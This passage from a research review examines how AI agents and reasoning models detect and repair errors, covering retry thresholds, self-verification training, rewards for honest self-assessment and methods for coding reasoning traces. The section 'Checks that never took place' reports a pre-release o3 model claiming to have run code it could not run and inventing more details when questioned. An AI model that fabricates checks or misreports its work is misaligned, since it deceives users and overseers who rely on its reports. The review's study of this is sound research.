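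The agents that detected the most errors tended to repair the fewest, so detection and repair evidently vary separately. Luo and colleagues emphasise that the repair rate correlates almost perfectly with final accuracy (0.98), but part of that correlation is built in, because each successful repair raises final accuracy. In their figures, the accuracy of the first solutions also correlates with final accuracy at 0.98. With ten agents, it is hard to conclude more than that strong agents do well at both first solutions and repair.

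### What the agents' checks consist of

Because most of these checks rely on tools, the detection rate measures both how well agents choose their checks and how informative the computer's output is. The same models might do much worse if they could only reread their work.

The 99.53% also includes some very weak checks. Listing a directory to confirm that a file exists counts as verification, and the check passes if the file is there, even if nobody has tested its contents. This probably explains some of the missed errors. An error exposed by a check counts as detected even if the agent at first overlooks it in the output. The study therefore measures what the first checks reveal, which can differ from what the agent concludes.

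Agents can also find errors in later checks. On average, final accuracy was 25.4 percentage points higher than that of the first solutions. Multiplying each agent's rates shows that repairs of errors exposed by the first checks account for about 18.5 of those points. Most of the rest must come from fixing wrong solutions that had passed the first checks. These fixes account for nearly half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gain. An agent's eventual detection rate may therefore be well above 61%.

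All ten agents used the same scaffold, the program that connects a model to the terminal. It requires an analysis, a plan and a set of commands at every turn. Its basic instructions don't include testing the solution, but this routine may still encourage checking. Luo and colleagues accept that other scaffolds could change the figures.

Three language models produced the labels. The researchers checked them against human-reviewed labels in only 20 sessions, and the models matched 77% to 87% of the time. In the full study, all three models agreed exactly on where the first solution was complete in 74% of sessions, and a majority vote settled most of the rest. If the models misplace this point, the evaluator tests the wrong version. For example, if they mark it too late, the "first" solution may already include a repair.

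Finally, a repair counts as successful if the end state is correct, whether the agent fixed the exposed fault, as it did in the Coq session, or started over.

### When nobody reports the error

A missed error does more harm when later work depends on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous ones. Hidden tests graded every request, but the agents never saw the results. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

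The agents usually declared a request finished once their own tests passed. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, without saying who wrote it, the models were right 53% of the time. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents extended a single software feature in stages and could see the whole session, yet after a failed stage they did not notice the error in 94.9% of the following stages.

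After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their missed errors when told only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. Many errors therefore remained because the agent didn't know they existed, and some of the others because it couldn't locate them. But most remained even after the repair attempt, so better detection would not have been enough to fix them.

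*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in engineering simulations, where agents submitted code that passed their own checks but failed an independent evaluation. Its detailed analysis covers 249 failed submissions and no successful ones, so it can help explain why the checks miss errors, but it can't show how often code that passes them is correct.

### When a flag justifies a retry

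Even an accurate verdict helps only if acting on it does more good than harm. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) works out when it does for a system that replaces every flagged answer with a new attempt.

Suppose the system flags N answers, and a share π of them are wrong. This share is the precision of the flags, which was 92.65% for the terminal agents. Retrying repairs NπR wrong answers and ruins N(1 − π)D right ones, so the number of right answers changes by

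N × [πR − (1 − π)D].

The change is positive only if πR is greater than (1 − π)D, which means

π > D / (R + D).

The rule follows from the accuracy formula given earlier. If R = 0.20 and D = 0.10, the threshold is 0.10/0.30, or one third. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged answers are wrong. Retrying repairs 8 of them and ruins 6 of the 60 right ones, a net gain of 2. If only 30 are wrong, retrying repairs 6 and ruins 7 of the 70 right ones, so leaving all 100 alone would have been better.

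The rule does not include the detection rate, but precision depends on both that rate and the accuracy of the first answers. A checker that flags 61% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones has a precision of about 93% when a third of the answers are right. When 95% are right, its precision falls to about a quarter, which is below the threshold in the example, so checking that helps a weak system can harm a more accurate one.

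Clearing the threshold doesn't prove that a system can detect errors. With R = 0.40 and D = 0.02, System B needs a precision of only 5%, and it reaches 40% by flagging everything. The ten terminal agents clear the threshold comfortably, and would even if they ruined every correct solution they wrongly flagged.

The rule also weights gains and losses equally and ignores the resources that retrying uses. If a flagged answer goes to a competent person instead, that person will rarely make a right answer wrong, so D is close to 0 and even imprecise flags can improve accuracy, though the improvement may not be worth the person's time.

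### An experiment with a low repair rate

Hegde tested the rule on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model that solved 27.8% of 1,319 grade-school word problems on its first attempt. The flags came from a small classifier trained on labelled solutions, not from the model's own verdict. The classifier's features included whether the written equations were true and whether the solution used the numbers in the question.

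The classifier flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. The retries corrected 58 of the wrong answers (R = 12.3%) and made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong (D = 74.6%). At those rates, retrying breaks even at a precision of D/(R + D) = 85.9%, which the classifier exceeded by less than two points. The net gain was 8 answers, which was not statistically significant.

The retries look much like fresh attempts. They solved 75 of the 540 problems, compared with 67 at first. On a separate set of failures from the training problems, retries that used a diagnosis of the error repaired 18.5%, compared with 15.1% for retries without one.

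If the repair and damage rates had stayed the same, perfect flags would have added about 66 correct answers with 540 retries. Keeping the existing flags and doubling the repair rate would have added as many. Hegde concludes that repair is the bottleneck for this model, although a better detector would flag different errors, which might be easier or harder to repair.

The repair rate was low partly because about two thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation to fix. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but the first step makes no sense, and the right answer is 18. The classifier did not flag it.

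To catch such errors, Hegde turned each solution into a small program, changed one number in the question, and compared the program's result with the model's answer to the new question. When the price rises to $5, the program gives 205 but the model answers 450, which counts against the original solution. Of the solutions that could be tested this way, 31.6% were right, rising to 60.6% among those where the program's result matched the model's new answer. But the test also rejected 45.5% of the right solutions, often because the model got the new question wrong. Using the test to choose between the first answer and the retry raised accuracy only to 28.96%, again not a significant gain.

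### Training for answers and training for verdicts

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to solve problems also makes it a better judge of solutions. The study trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models with rewards for right answers, and another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were right. The judging copy saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always giving the same verdict would earn only half the reward.

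The table shows how accurately each version judged solutions by a different model, a distilled version of R1:

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems hardly changed the smallest model's judgement and made the 3-billion-parameter model's worse. Chen and colleagues also tracked the smallest model's verdicts on its own solutions during training and found that these didn't improve either. The largest model is a partial exception, because training it to solve problems improved its judgement by most of the amount that training it to judge solutions did.

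The evidence for the smallest model is weaker than it seems. Training the model to solve problems raised its majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%, so there was little improvement in solving that could have carried over to judging.

The reverse effect was stronger. The copies trained only to judge solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve, averaging 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. They also wrote less, with the largest model using about a quarter as many tokens when trained to judge. Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned when a check was needed and stopped writing empty ones. In support, they used GPT-4.1 to put errors into partial solutions and found that the version trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the others. They don't report a matching test with error-free partial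 solutions, which would show how much of the advantage came from catching the errors.

If a model checks answers by working them out itself, training it to judge may also give it practice in solving, which could explain why both abilities improved. The results support measuring verification separately from solving, at least in small models on mathematics, but they don't show that verification relies on a separate mechanism.

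Luo and colleagues found a similar effect in terminal agents. A smaller model produced a complete solution, and GLM-5.2 then checked and repaired it. They trained the smaller model only on GLM-5.2's part of the successful sessions. Across three models, final accuracy rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, which was 4.5 to 8.6 points more than the gain from training on sessions that GLM-5.2 had carried out from start to finish. The first solutions also improved, by 5.5 points on average, although the training text included only what came after a first solution. But GLM-5.2's part often included new code, so the smaller models may have learned to write better solutions as well as to check them.

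### Rewarding an honest assessment

A model can learn from the answer key when a problem has a numerical answer, but proofs have no such key, so DeepSeek-AI trained self-assessment directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They then noticed that a model asked to write and evaluate a proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The same model could improve its proofs when someone else pointed out the problems.

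They therefore had the model write a proof and a self-evaluation with a score, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the model's own score) × (quality of its written evaluation)

A response also had to follow the required format to earn anything. The accuracy of the model's own score is 1 minus the difference between it and the verifier's score. If the written evaluation gets full marks, the rewards are:

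| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that submits a worthless proof earns some reward only if it doesn't claim that the proof is perfect. If only the proof were rewarded, the model would get nothing either way and have no reason to admit the failure. The model can earn more by finding and fixing the flaws before it submits the proof.

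A verifier may correctly give a flawed proof a score of 0 while reporting a flaw that isn't there. Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier to check whether the stated problems exist and justify the score. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the first verifier's evaluations from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second verifier also supplied those quality ratings, so the improvement may partly reflect its own biases. But the method addresses a gap in most detection rates, which count a flag as correct even if the system has identified the wrong fault.

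The trained model also used its own assessments to revise. On 31 difficult competition problems, its proofs improved as Shao and colleagues allowed more rounds, up to eight, in which it saw its previous proof and its evaluation of that proof. When they chose among 32 proofs by the model's own scores, the chosen proofs were much better than average. The final verifier graded this test, and it came from the same line of training as the model that wrote the proofs, so the two may miss the same errors.

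In a much larger search, one model wrote, checked and revised proofs, and mathematicians graded the best ones. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

In this search, a proof had to pass 64 separate checks to be accepted early, so a pass was much stronger evidence of correctness than it was for the terminal agents. If each check had only a 10% chance of finding a flaw, and the checks were independent, a flawed proof would pass all 64 about once in 850 attempts. But checks by the same model are not independent, and a flaw that the model never recognises will pass every check.

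Shao and colleagues show that a model can be trained to give informative assessments of its own proofs. They don't report results for a model given the same amount of computation but trained without the self-assessment reward, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from that reward and how much from better proofs and a very large search.

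## Reading and coding traces

Someone who reads a terminal agent's session can tell whether it repaired its faulty solution or started over, which a correct final state doesn't show. In the Coq session, the compiler's output is the check, the model's remark about a misused assumption is the diagnosis, and the rewritten part of the proof is the repair. Reading shows what the model checked, whether the diagnosis was right and whether the repair followed from it. Reading therefore gives the most direct evidence about targeting, which the rates d, f, R and D don't measure.

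Researchers code the traces to turn their reading into data. They split each trace into passages and give each passage a label from a written list called the coding scheme.

### How to code a trace

It is easy to read traces badly, because anyone who looks through thousands of them for a moment of insight will find one. R1-Zero's "aha moment" is a selected example of this kind. A sound procedure makes such selection harder:

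1. Choose the traces by a rule, such as a random sample, before reading any of them.
2. Work out the labels and their borderline cases on a small pilot set, then fix them and code new traces.
3. Hide from the coders whether the final answer was right.
4. Have two coders label the same traces independently, and measure how far they agree.
5. Search for traces that contradict each pattern the coders think they have found.

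The third rule is hard to apply to self-correction because nobody can judge a diagnosis without knowing what the mistake was. One solution is to code in two passes. The first coders record only the steps in the text (checking a product, naming a cause, starting again), and other coders then decide whether the named cause is the real one.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two coders each call 90% of checks "empty", and do so at random. They will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the checks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

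κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the two coders actually agree on 85% of the checks, κ is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor.

If coders notice that good repairs tend to follow a correctly named cause, they should look for counterexamples. These are traces in which the model names the right cause but doesn't repair the error, or repairs the error after naming a wrong cause or none at all. If such traces are common, naming the cause probably doesn't produce the repair.

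### Right answers with a false step

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, followed much of this procedure with physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They kept text-only questions that had one exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning, which left 99. They used nine of these for a pilot and dropped 11 as ill-posed or ambiguous. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution in numbered steps to each of the remaining 79, which gave 237 traces. The close reading also revealed that the exam's reference answers to 16 of the 99 questions were wrong or physically unsound.

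Coders recorded whether the final answer was right and which step contained the first false statement. They didn't count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, but they did count a false statement, even if the model later corrected it. They therefore coded a trace with a successful self-correction as containing an error.

In the pilot, six people coded 18 traces. Pairs of coders agreed on the final answer 93.0% of the time and on whether the trace contained an error 85.9% of the time, but they named the same first faulty step only 43.4% of the time. When they discussed their differences, they found that exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement. Yeadon and colleagues dropped two labels after the pilot. Coders gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of their judgements, so that label carried almost no information, and they mostly used only two categories for the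 type of error.

For the main study, physicists coded 174 of the traces, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 coded all of them in a structured debate. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In 79.3% of the traces that both sides had coded, they agreed on whether there was an error. Where both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance (κ ≈ 0.43).

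In the end, 130 traces had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer and at least one false step. So about 16% of the right answers came with flawed reasoning, but most of the flaws did little harm:

| Role of the false step | Traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 | The model states that a certain matrix has rank 1, then calculates the rank properly several steps later |
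| In a claim the answer didn't need | 7 | The model misdescribes the phase of a wave, but the question asks for its amplitude |
| In a calculation whose error didn't affect the answer | 7 | The same wrong factor, 1 or −1, enters twice and cancels |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 | The model infers that a violin's resonance frequency falls from the fact that its amplitude falls |

In the violin case, putting a mute on the bridge does lower the frequency, but it does so by adding mass. Only these two traces reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. The eight traces in the first row include genuine repairs. A reader who knew only that a trace contained an error might count such a repair against the model.

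The numbers are small, and the lead author settled 16 of the 24 labels. The labelers also had the reference answers, which Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge could make subtle errors easier to miss in traces with right answers. The true number may therefore be higher than 24.

Their main experiment shows how strongly such knowledge can affect a judge, at least if the judge is a language model. Seven models looked for errors in 82 solutions with wrong answers. The prompt included an answer described as known to be correct, and warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. When the researchers replaced the true answer with the solution's own wrong one, the share of solutions the models flagged fell by 65.9 percentage points, to 38.9 points below the share they flagged when given no answer. In 177 cases, a model given no answer had identified the exact faulty step. In 98 of those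 cases, the same model accepted the solution when given the false answer.

The reverse happened with 50 sound solutions. When the prompt presented a wrong answer as correct, the rate of flagged errors rose by 58.0 points, and 82.9% of the new flags were for an intermediate step rather than the conclusion. The supplied answer evidently led the models to find faults in sound reasoning. Human coders may be less suggestible, but the result casts doubt on automatic labels from models that were shown the answer, such as those GPT-4o produced for Nyandwi and colleagues.

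### What a reflection contains

A coding scheme for self-correction has to divide reflection more finely than "wait" or "let me check". Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, use 17 categories of reasoning step, of which these matter most here:

- **Self-monitoring:** the model reviews its work for errors or inconsistencies.
- **Causal attribution:** it names the reason why something went wrong or right.
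- **Strategy regulation:** it adjusts its overall approach in response.

They have a separate label for leaving the current line of reasoning and trying another. One of R1's traces on a geometry problem contains most of the sequence. The problem gives a quadrilateral an area of 288, but R1 calculates from the coordinates in the accompanying drawing code that the triangle around it has an area of only 81. It notes the contradiction, works out that the coordinates are only for drawing and use a different scale, and starts over without them. A count of restarts would group this with the baker's lucky second attempt, but the text shows that R1 had identified what to avoid before it restarted.

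Chen and colleagues examined what two open reasoning models, R1 and QwQ, did after reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. The models' checks rarely corrected a wrong answer. R1 corrected only five, and all five corrections were changes of format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have revealed a mistake.

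Reading a trace shows whether a check could have failed, which Kang and colleagues could not learn from counting confirmatory reflections. Repeating a calculation may catch an arithmetic slip, but a model that misread the question will probably misread it again.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace just after the wrong answer and used instructions and examples to get the model to name the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. With this help, the models corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%), so they could solve many problems that they had failed to correct on their own.

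The 43 corrections don't show that diagnosis led to the right answers, because Chen and colleagues report no plain retries from the same point and gave the instructions only after wrong answers. Reading the 43 successful continuations could help by showing how many name the actual mistake and change the step that contains it.

The labels are less reliable for diagnosis than for more common kinds of step. People coded 9,841 of the 277,534 steps and a language model coded the rest. Agreement between the model and the human coders was good when all labels were pooled (κ = 0.811), but it averaged 0.594 across categories because it was lower for rare ones, including causal attribution. Both figures may be too high, because the human coders, who also wrote the paper, corrected labels that a model had already filled in, and people tend to leave a plausible suggestion alone.

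The finding may also apply only to older models. In MiniMax-M2, a newer reasoning model, self-monitoring was more common in traces with correct answers, unlike in the earlier models. Its reflections were still mostly self-monitoring and rarely named a cause.

### Letting a program check the steps

Disagreements between coders disappear if a program can decide whether each step is valid. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems for which this is possible. A problem might state how many manatees live in a salt marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has, then ask for the number of organs in the marsh. The generator that writes the problem also records which quantities each calculation needs. To be valid, a trace must meet four conditions:

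1. It defines every quantity before using it.
2. Each step uses exactly the inputs that the problem requires.
3. The arithmetic is correct.
4. The last step calculates the quantity in the question.

One study trained small models, with 124 million parameters, only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers had invalid traces. On problems with 23 operations, the share was 31.6% (750 of 2,376).

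More than half of those 750 traces were well formed and had no arithmetic errors. They failed because a step used the wrong quantity or, in a few cases, one that wasn't in the problem. A person checking only the arithmetic would have accepted them, so a coder needs to compare each step with the question as well as with the previous step.

The program can also miss errors. It rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity has the right value, but it doesn't check which operation combines the inputs, so a trace that adds where it should multiply can pass. Some right answers are luck, since a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

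Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces whose opening words and numbers they had scrambled. It scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, about the same as the model trained on clean traces (58.0%), even though none of its traces were valid. A model can therefore solve problems without its traces being readable arguments for its answers. The researchers treat traces as observations of what a model does and caution against reading them as measurements of its internal process.

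None of the training traces in these experiments contained a mistake and its repair, so the results concern valid derivations rather than self-correction. But the method would work well for studying self-correction. A program given the required inputs and values could record which step introduces an error, whether the model later flags that step or a correct one, and whether the new version is right.

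### Checks that never took place

Reading a trace sometimes shows that a check never happened. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, yet it repeatedly claimed to have run some, in one conversation saying it had used Python to find and test a large prime number. It also told users that it had done calculations on a laptop outside the chat. When users questioned such claims, it often made up more to defend them.

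An outcome benchmark would have missed this, because a model can give a right answer and still invent the calculation behind it. Transluce could tell the claims were false because it knew which tools the model had. For an agent with real tools, a coder can check each claimed test against the command log. Transluce was searching for untruthful behaviour, so its examples show that a model can invent checks but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

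### What readers can't see

Outsiders can't read the reasoning traces of many commercial models. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 provided only summaries of their reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. Even the summaries can be missing. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found that the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of responses under three different prompts, although the models averaged between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning.

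A summary may leave out a failed attempt or compress a long check into "I verified the result", so coders can't use it to judge whether a diagnosis was right. Most research on reflections therefore uses open models. Yeadon and colleagues could study commercial ones because they asked for solutions in numbered steps, but those solutions are answers written for a reader. The models may already have made and repaired other mistakes in reasoning that only the companies can see.

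Even full access to the traces wouldn't show whether a self-correction is genuine, since the editing experiments showed that some written steps hardly affect the answer. A label such as "causal attribution" describes the text of a passage. Saying that the model realised its mistake is a claim about the computation, and it needs support from an intervention or a measurement of internal states, even when the text sounds like a person thinking aloud. Traces may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

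### One trace, line by line

Coding is most useful when each label leads to a test. Suppose the baker again fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 147, then packs the remaining rolls in bags of six. How many bags can the baker fill? The answer is 5. Here is an invented trace with a label for each line and a test that the label calls for:

| Line | Label | Quantitative test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 × 15 = 170. | False step | Sample the sum many times and count how often the model writes 170 |
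| 2. 170 − 147 = 23, which fills 3 bags. | Candidate answer | Force an answer here and see whether the model already gives 5 |
| 3. Wait, let me check. 170 − 147 = 23. Yes. | Self-monitoring, repeats a step | Remove the line, let the model continue, and compare accuracy |
| 4. But 12 × 14 is 168, and one more roll on each tray should add 12, not 2. | Self-monitoring, finds the error | Plant 170 in some traces and 180 in others, and count the objections to each |
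| 5. I must have taken 12 × 5 as 50. | Causal attribution | Substitute a wrong cause and see whether line 6 changes |
| 6. It is 60, so the product is 180. That leaves 33 rolls, which fill 5 bags. | Targeted repair | Compare the repair rate with that of plain retries |
| 7. Another way: 147 rolls are 9 trays and 12 rolls, so 2 trays and 3 rolls are left. That is 33 again. | Check by a second method | Put a wrong result before the line and see whether the model follows the check |
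| 8. The answer is 5. | Final answer | Score it on an outcome benchmark |

Under the rules Yeadon and colleagues used, the first error is in line 1, and the trace would belong with the eight whose false step was exploratory or repaired. Kang and colleagues would count one corrective reflection, the change from 3 bags to 5. Neither label would show that the first check was useless and the second found the mistake.

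Two careful coders could still disagree about line 7. One might label it a change of strategy, because the model counts in trays instead of multiplying, and the other might label it ordinary self-monitoring, because the model already has its answer. A good coding scheme would settle this in the pilot, for example by reserving "strategy change" for cases where the model has abandoned its earlier method.

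Line 5 is harder to judge. A coder would probably accept its diagnosis as correct because it fits the arithmetic (120 + 50 is 170). But the model may have written 170 for some other reason and found a plausible explanation afterwards. If the model still reaches 180 after researchers replace line 5 with a wrong cause, the repair didn't depend on the diagnosis.
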